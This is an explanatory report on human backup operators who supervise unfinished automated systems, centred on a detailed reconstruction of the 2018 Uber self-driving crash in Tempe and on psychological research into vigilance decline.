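# Human backup operators for learning systems and the evidence on when they work

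## What a backup operator is and what has to go right

A backup operator is a person whose main task is to watch an automated system and step in when it fails. The best-known example is the test driver, or safety driver, of a self-driving car, who sits behind the wheel while software steers, accelerates and brakes. For most of a shift, the driver must be ready to take over but does not need to. In 2018 Uber's self-driving division told its test drivers to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, to watch both the road and the software, and to log anything unusual on a tablet in the dashboard. They could take over by steering, braking or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob on the console. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation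 Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

Companies use backup operators because some failures show up only in the real world, so a system has to operate there before anyone knows that it is safe alone. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, requires a company to log 50,000 miles with a test driver in the seat before it can test an ordinary car without one, and 500,000 miles for a heavy truck. In June 2026, thirty-six companies held the permit for testing with a driver and six held the permit for testing without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Engineers play a similar role outside transport when they watch over AI agents, which are programs that carry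 out computer tasks in many steps and choose each step themselves.

### Backup operators and their neighbours

It is easy to confuse the backup operator's job with those of several other people who share control with a machine. The usual way to sort these jobs on the road is the scale from 0 to 5 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering body SAE International. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are enough to place the backup operator.

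At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, and the person may attend to something else as long as they can take over when an alert, called a takeover request, sounds. Until then, the person has no duty to monitor the road or the system, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group. At Level 4 the system drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver there, even when something goes wrong.

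A self-driving test car fits this scale awkwardly because its level describes its maker's goal. Uber was aiming for Level 4, where the person inside is a passenger, but its software could not yet drive at that level, so the person in the seat had to watch as constantly as any Level 2 driver. The California DMV treats a car as autonomous if its maker designed it with the aim of reaching Level 3, 4 or 5, whether or not someone inside is monitoring it. Similarly, SAE International's standard defines a person's role as the one the design assigns them, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The scale therefore specifies who should be watching but provides no evidence that anyone is.

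A backup operator differs from the owner of a Level 2 car mostly in the purpose of the trip and the relation to an employer. The owner wants to get somewhere in a product that its maker considers finished, while the backup operator is at work, on a route chosen by someone else, in a car expected to go wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide, divides the job into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. It recommends hiring people who like new technology but are "not naively confident" in it.

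The more important contrast is with a Level 3 driver, who waits for a takeover request. A test driver has to act without one, because an unfinished system can fail without detecting that anything is wrong (a silent failure). California's DMV therefore defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the system, and can take physical control immediately at any time.

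People can also help from a distance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant may be able to order the car to stop, and California requires this ability. But the assistant typically steps in when the vehicle requests help, and a vehicle that misreads a situation with full confidence will not request it.

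A reviewer who approves actions beforehand has a different job. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a set of files, and the software shows an engineer an approval prompt, which asks whether to allow or refuse that step. The agent waits for the answer, so the engineer doesn't have to react quickly to prevent harm, and a bad action goes ahead only if the engineer allows it. This safeguard fails if the engineer clicks "allow" without taking in the command. If the engineer instead gives the agent general permission and watches it work, ready to interrupt, the engineer becomes a backup operator in the strict sense.

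### Systems that are still changing

The backup operators discussed here supervise learning systems rather than mature machines. Training or software updates are still changing a learning system's behaviour while it is in use, and its developer deploys it partly to find out how it fails. This report calls that practice exploratory deployment. In discussing Uber's car, the NTSB said that anyone developing such a system should expect errors, failures and newly exposed limitations, and that a developer who does this on public roads has to plan for their effects on other people.

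A finished product has a human backup in case of failures that the maker believes it has mostly eliminated. In exploratory deployment, a company runs the system partly to collect failures, and it hopes the operator will keep them from hurting anyone.

It also means that the operator's knowledge goes stale. An experienced test driver learns how often the system fails, in what ways, and with how much warning. The driver might know, for example, that the car brakes late behind buses but copes well with roundabouts. The next update may fix the braking but make the car worse at roundabouts, and the driver's experience then directs attention to the wrong places. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a briefing at least once a day on what has changed since the crew's last test and on the system's known limits, along with periodic written tests on the current hardware and software. California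 DMV requires training that matches the driver's experience to the technical maturity of the system. Both are sensible, but a briefing can cover only the changes that the engineers know about, and road tests are meant to uncover an update's unintended effects.

### The argument for relying on a person

A company that puts an unfinished system on a public road with a person beside it is relying on an argument, usually an unspoken one. It has five premises, and they are the five conditions on which the safeguard rests:

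1. The operator is watching when the system fails.
2. The operator recognises the failure.
3. The operator has enough time to act.
4. The operator acts correctly.
5. The operator works for an organisation that keeps all of the above true.

If all the conditions in the list above hold, a failure of the system does not turn into harm. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar argument for road tests. It requires that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that the failure profile is one a human can supervise. The list has no separate line for the failure profile because it affects several of the conditions. Rare failures make it harder to keep watching, failures that look like normal driving are hard to recognise, and sudden ones leave little time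 to respond.

Time is the condition that the operator can do least about. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Within it, the operator has to see the problem, understand it, decide what to do and move a hand or foot. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Uber allowed its cars to drive themselves in the Tempe area, a car covers about 20 metres every second. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. In driving, the time budget depends on speed, sight lines and brakes. A company can lengthen it by having its cars drive more slowly or warn the operator earlier, but not by training the operator.

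All the conditions must hold, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator is watching during 95 percent of failures, recognises 95 percent of those, has enough time to act on 95 percent of the ones he or she recognises, and then does the right thing 95 percent of the time. The chance that everything goes right is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, so an operator who is good at every part of the job would still fail to handle nearly one failure in five. If the car swerves with a quarter of a second's notice, the chance of having enough time is close to zero, and so is the overall chance of success, however alert the operator is.

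The organisation sets the numbers in that multiplication, so it isn't a separate factor. It decides how long the shifts are, what training people get, how fast the cars go, and whether anyone checks that the operator's eyes are on the road. A conscientious operator at a badly run company may well prevent a crash on a particular night, but the company has no good reason to expect the same the next night, and the argument for using operators as a safeguard depends on that expectation.

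### From failures to harm

The chance that the operator does not prevent harm, given a failure that needed intervention, is the miss probability. In the invented case above it was about 19 percent. It enters a simple relation:

**rate of harm = rate of failures needing intervention × miss probability**

Koopman and Osyk use the same product when they treat the car and its supervisor as one system, whose failures include software failures that the person does not catch.

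The safety of a supervised test depends on how well the operators perform as well as on the quality of the software. In another invented example, a fleet drives one million miles a year, and its software needs an operator to intervene once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times a year. If the operators' miss probability is 2 percent, two of those failures end in harm. A new version of the software that fails half as often would reduce this to one harmful event a year if the operators performed just as well. But people tend to watch a reliable system less closely, and if the miss probability rises to 4 percent, the fleet is back to two harmful events a year.

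The relation simplifies in two ways. It leaves out the harm that operators cause, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was driving safely. It also treats prevention as all or nothing, when braking late may result in an injury instead of a death. It is still the right place to start when comparing testing programmes, provided that somebody can estimate the two numbers on the right-hand side.

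### Why success is hard to measure

Even in large programmes, serious failures are far too rare to estimate how likely a single company's operators are to miss one. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The California State Assembly reports that companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, close to half of them with no driver on board. Across the United States, the federal regulator has received reports of two deaths and seven serious injury crashes since it began collecting them in 2021, counting cars with and without a driver.

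A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Operators who miss one dangerous failure in ten would still catch 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). By the time a company has collected enough failures to rule out that miss rate, it has probably updated the software several times, so the earlier cases come from old versions of the system.

The catches are hard to count as well. When a test driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody knows whether the car would have hit the cyclist or braked by itself. Developers can replay the scene in simulation without the driver's action, but the result is still an inference. Some misses go uncounted too. If the car runs a red light while the operator looks elsewhere, and the junction happens to be empty, the safeguard has failed but there is no crash to reveal it.

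California tried for years to measure this through disengagements, the switches from automated to manual control. Companies had to report each one that followed a failure of the technology or that safety required. The count depends on the operator as well as the car, so the software looks worse with a nervous operator who takes over often and better with an inattentive one who seldom does. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium largely avoids the term "disengagement" because people in the industry also use it when a test ends or a driver wants a rest.

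The state dropped these reports in April 2026. Companies testing automated cars now report hard braking by the automated system on faster roads, malfunctions that made a test driver take over, and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. These events are easier to define, but they still don't show what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened.

Researchers often measure something easier instead, usually attention. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a course in Sydney. An infrared camera tracked where each person's head was pointing, and the researchers compared this with the positions of the pedestrians and vehicles that the car's sensors had detected. They classed attention as low in 10 of the 25 laps. Head direction is a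 useful but rough guide to whether people were watching, and the method does not detect drowsiness. The experiment could not test whether the same people would have recognised a failure and dealt with it in time.

Accident investigators can often use video, sensor logs and phone records from a crash to work out which condition failed and by how many seconds. But they are called in only after the backup operator has failed to prevent a crash, so their reports are much better evidence of how human backup fails than of how often it fails.

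## The 2018 Tempe crash, step by step

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup operator, was alone in the driver's seat. She had been in the job for nine months and had covered the same route in automated mode 73 times.

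One camera filmed Vasquez, others filmed the road, and the software logged what it detected and planned. The NTSB could therefore reconstruct the last few seconds in unusual detail, which makes it possible to check the five conditions one at a time.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a wide avenue with street lighting. Herzberg was walking towards its lane from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The table combines the software log with the NTSB's analysis of the video.

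| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label is "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Label changes to "other" (unknown object); predicted to stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
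| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency and suppresses braking, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left, which switches off automated control |
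| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an object labeled "other" would stay still. It also used the object's recent positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily into the car's path.

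The software also could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing this way, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

This was a silent failure. The sensors worked and the system reported no fault, so until the last fifth of a second before impact, Vasquez could have learned of the danger only by looking at the road.

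### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The car could brake harder than that, at an average of 0.92 g on that road, according to police calculations.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the car could then still avoid a collision within its braking limits, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

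Uber told investigators it feared false alarms, in which the unfinished software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car manoeuvre violently. That fear was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking.

But the remedy left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" and adds that Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. The software could not reliably tell real emergencies from false ones, so Uber left that judgement to the operator, who had one second to make it and received no alert when that second began.

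The lost second probably mattered less than the late recognition. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because its own limits let the braking build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph.

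The car already had another safeguard, a Volvo system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had this system switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

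After the crash, Volvo simulated what its automatic braking system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a real car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

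### What the operator could have done

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console instead of watching the road. In the last three minutes or so before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

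Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone was in her bag and that she had been monitoring the logging tablet on the dashboard. The tablet's records show that she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes and that it displayed nothing that needed a response. The camera did not capture the phone's screen, so the finding that she was watching it is based on the streaming records and the direction of her gaze. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of experience as factors.

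An operator who was watching the road would probably have recognised the danger. The dashboard video that police released is very dark, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an operator would have seen Herzberg.

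The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, depending on the moment from which the time is measured. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a long curve beneath an overpass. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so even a careful one might have missed her. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, with Herzberg clearly visible in the next lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, would have stopped in time.

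Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, criticises the police reconstruction for ignoring evidence that people supervise a self-driving car less well than they drive an ordinary one. The objection also applies to some extent to the NTSB's estimate, which is for an attentive driver. An operator who sees a pedestrian also has to judge whether the car will brake itself, and waiting to find out leaves less time to react. The wait could easily use up two seconds, but an operator with four would still have some time left.

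A warning from the car might not have been enough either. Earlier in the trip, the software had alerted Vasquez that it was about to hand back control, and she took control three seconds later. One response is weak evidence, but if she had needed as long in the emergency, an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late, and so would the one in Volvo's simulation, at 2.5 seconds. Someone who was already watching the road would probably have had enough time to respond.

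The crash provides little evidence of whether Vasquez would have acted correctly with three seconds to respond, because she steered only two hundredths of a second before the impact and braked after it. She had passed a training course in which operators practised with motorised dummies on a closed track, which was reason to think she could handle a pedestrian in the road if she saw one.

### How Uber ran the job

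At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. It had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job but had no background in safety management.

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car. The driver watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other recorded events on a laptop. According to Lauren Smiley's 2022 Wired feature *‘I’m the Operator’*, the driver would ideally call out each cyclist, pedestrian or stop sign, and the colleague would confirm that the system had detected it. This gave the driver a reason to keep looking and quickly exposed anything the software had missed.

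Uber then moved to one operator per car. It told the NTSB this let it run more test vehicles, and the new tablet made logging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified logging, but found that the lone operator still had more to do than before, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. Some employees told Wired they had heard the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles. Uber denied that cost was a factor.

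Uber wanted its test cars to cover a lot of miles. Employees recalled leaders telling operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the company was boasting of 84,000 a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a solo operator would typically test only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were very uneasy about the move to solo operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that some car operators seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He asked for a second operator in every car and a much smaller fleet.

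Uber banned operators from using phones while driving and could dismiss them for doing so. It also had video of operators on every trip, but supervisors rarely looked at it, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The company kept records only of checks that found a violation. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to feel spied on.

Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, 18 is a minimum and a poor measure of how common phone use was. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who was also dismissed, had designed the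 office poster warning operators not to look at their phones. Both men said they would not have taken out a phone with a colleague beside them. They had an interest in saying so, but a colleague would at least have seen them do it.

Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Her disciplinary record was clean, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017. Uber based that reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it was not evidence that she watched the road.

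Nobody outside the company was checking either. Arizona did not require companies to submit an application to test self-driving cars with a person inside. The state had set up an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

The fifth condition had therefore failed well before the night of the crash. Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed an inattentive operator, and it was not using the camera that could have shown the same thing. It relied mainly on an internal rule, without regular checks, to keep operators watching the road, even though it knew from its own disciplinary cases that some operators broke the phone rule.

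### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It put two people in each car again. A new camera system tracked the gaze of the person in the driver's seat, sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. Before the crash, the limit was ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half.

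Uber also changed the car. The software now kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber removed action suppression and reported no rise in hard braking from false alarms, at least at speeds up to 25 mph. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking system could stay on. Once Uber had a strong reason to remove the technical obstacle that had kept that system off, it did so in about nine months.

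Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. This evidence is weaker because the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

Organisational changes took longer. Uber created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. The company expected a full safety management system to take four or five years. The NTSB thought these reforms might bring the greatest long-term benefit.

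Nobody can tell from Uber's later record which change helped most, because the company made them all at once and also drove far more slowly. The lower speed alone helps both the operator and the software, since a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop from 25 mph that it needs from 45 mph.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, but it still named the operator's failure first.

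In 2019 a prosecutor in Arizona decided not to bring a criminal case against Uber, but in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer and the people who had designed the car and the road (Streetsblog, *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, Reuters, 2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal website).

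*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known account of why people might blame the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term "moral crumple zone" applies when people blame an operator who had only limited control over what the system did.

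One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Elish does not claim that blame always falls on the operators. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

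Within a day or so of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, but he or she left open charges against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Vasquez had no say in how the software classified pedestrians, when it braked, whether Volvo's emergency braking system was on, or how many people sat in the car. A technical programme manager at Uber later told the lead detective by phone that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road.

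Vasquez was streaming a show at work, against a rule she knew, while responsible for a two-tonne vehicle in traffic. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, she had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and she controlled where she looked. Some of her former colleagues were among her harshest critics. Beltran, who had lost his own job over a phone, told Wired that what she did was far worse.

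That reply is right about the operator's conduct. She was more than a bystander to the system's failure, and Elish's concept fits her less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but she had placed the phone in the console before the drive began, which looks more like a choice than a gradual loss of attention. Complacency may explain why that choice felt safe after so many uneventful laps.

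The reply does much less to excuse Uber. The company had already caught 18 other operators using phones, so it had good reason to expect that another would. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it "predictable and avoidable." Uber settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation. But prosecutors charged only the operator, and convicting her did nothing to make the next operator more likely to watch the road.

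## How long people can keep watching

Rafaela Vasquez was looking away from the road in the Tempe crash, so the first condition, that the operator is watching when the system fails, was not met. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1940s by asking people to watch for a rare event over a long period. They usually find a vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer of the events or respond more slowly as the task goes on.

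### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews in the book *Workload Transition*, reports that the airmen missed more and more blips as a watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and this began the research on how long people can keep watching.

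In the experiment Mackworth published in 1948, a person watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second, and had to report its occasional double steps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. That is roughly 100 to 150 ordinary steps for each double one.

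Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the remainder of a two-hour watch. The half-hour break fully restored accuracy.

Mackworth also added a second task to some of the two-hour watches. One group had to listen for a single telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection improved sharply after the call, although waiting for it had made them worse overall. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then. The warning made no difference. If that carries over to driving, telling operators that an unfinished car is likely to fail will not be enough to keep them watching it.

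Later experiments found that much of the decline happens even earlier. It is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Uber's operators in 2018 worked much longer than that before they were due a break.

### Why detection falls

On one account, attention is a limited supply that watching uses up faster than the mind can restore it. This explains why a rest helps. It also fits the finding that people do worse when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same, and when events come at irregular times, so that the watcher cannot relax between them. It explains less easily why Mackworth's telephone message helped, since the message gave nobody a rest.

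A rival explanation is that the task provides too little stimulation, so the watcher's mind wanders or the watcher carries on mechanically without taking much in. In some experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in performance. But a busier task does not reliably prevent the decline. In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, the performance of people watching three displays began to fall from the first signal.

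It is also possible that people see as well as before but become less willing to report what they see. Newcomers to a watching task tend to overestimate how common the signals are. As few appear, they learn the true rate and want stronger evidence before they respond. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes them miss more signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes an argument that motivation and effort cause much of this shift.

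Klein and Feltmate (2025) reviewed about 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement* and concluded that each explanation has some truth. Several causes often operate at once, in proportions that vary by task.

### Telling the causes apart

In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from something harmless, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before reporting one. Counting misses alone can't show which of the two has changed, but counting false alarms as well can help. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a loss of sensitivity produces more false alarms, while a stricter criterion produces fewer.

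Suppose an operator watches recorded drives that contain 100 real failures and 100 unusual but harmless events, and presses a button whenever they would take over. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Operator's state | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84 | 16 |
| Sensitivity has halved | 69 | 31 |
| Criterion is stricter | 69 | 7 |
| Looks away 18 percent of the time | 69 | 13 |

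The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The fresh operator has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. In the second row, d′ falls to 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. In the third, it is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, so this operator can tell failures from oddities as well as the fresh operator can, but needs more evidence before calling something a failure.

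The operator in the last row catches the same number of failures for a different reason. Hits and false alarms both fall because someone who isn't looking reports nothing. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.6, so the result looks like a mild loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn that it is difficult to tell these explanations apart using the theory.

The remedy depends on why the operator misses signals. Rest or a more conspicuous signal may help an operator who has lost sensitivity. If the operator's criterion for reporting a signal has drifted, practice with frequent failures is more promising, because people who train with frequent signals detect more of them even when signals become rare. Neither approach will help much if the operator is looking away, for example at a phone.

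Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity really falls. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found a decline in the vast majority of conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such declines could be illusions. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. Their experiment included harmless items that closely resembled the targets and so drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to those items and to the targets, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not declined.

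Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact exists but don't think it rules out lost sensitivity altogether. They also describe a reanalysis of one large data set that found evidence of lapses, when people fail to respond at all, instead of the loss of sensitivity that had first appeared. Lapses are probably the most worrying of the three for a backup operator, because during a lapse the operator doesn't respond even to an obvious hazard.

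### Time on task, boredom and sleep loss

A well-rested person can show the vigilance decrement within half an hour, and a break can reverse it, so tiredness does not fully explain the decline.

Someone short of sleep starts the shift impaired, and a short break will not make up for a lost night of sleep. Researchers often measure this impairment with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person repeatedly presses a button as soon as a timer appears, usually for ten minutes or less. Sleep loss causes slower responses and more lapses, usually defined in this test as responses that take half a second or longer. The effect appears even in a three-minute version, which is too short for time on task to matter much.

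Boredom depends more on how much the task gives people to do than on how long they have been watching. It can set in during the first few minutes on an empty road, and people relieve it by finding something else to do. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, and the operator's streaming of a television show looks more like a response to boredom than a sign of exhaustion.

People also become less attentive over days or weeks as they get used to a system that seldom needs them. In the Sydney experiment by Gerling Konrad and colleagues, all seven people acting as safety drivers paid normal attention on their first lap, but five had at least one later lap with low attention. The researchers put this down to growing confidence in the car, though with so few laps it is hard to separate that from monotony.

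### The objection that laboratory tasks are too dull

Watching a pointer go around a blank dial is very different from supervising a car in traffic, and some research supports the objection that the decrement is mainly a product of dull, artificial tasks. Psychologists have designed tasks to wear attention down quickly, including one that produces a decrement within three minutes. Mackworth's signal also lasted only a moment, whereas a pedestrian usually stays in view for several seconds. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Practice can also help. Fisk and Schneider found no decrement once people had practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic.

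The research began with trained, motivated radar observers who still missed enemy submarines while on duty. Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 studies from the 1970s, roughly half of them in industry, including work on factory inspectors. In these studies, people's criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter over time, while a marked loss of sensitivity was unlikely in typical conditions.

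Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) ran an experiment closer to the backup operator's job, in which people watched an automated engine display in a flight simulation and the automation failed only once. According to the online notes *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, people who were also steering and managing fuel were more likely to catch the failure if it happened in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. People who watched only the engine display did equally well in both periods.

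A varied road scene probably causes a smaller decline in performance than Mackworth's clock did, and the 10 percent figure should not be applied to safety drivers. But in the experiments with many sources, people missed signals throughout, even though they did not get much worse over several hours. A pedestrian may also stay in view for four seconds and still be missed if the operator doesn't look up in that time.

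### Drivers in their first month

Field studies of ordinary drivers show how often people look up. Two of the most detailed come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation. In both, researchers lent people a car with Level 2 automation for four weeks and filmed them.

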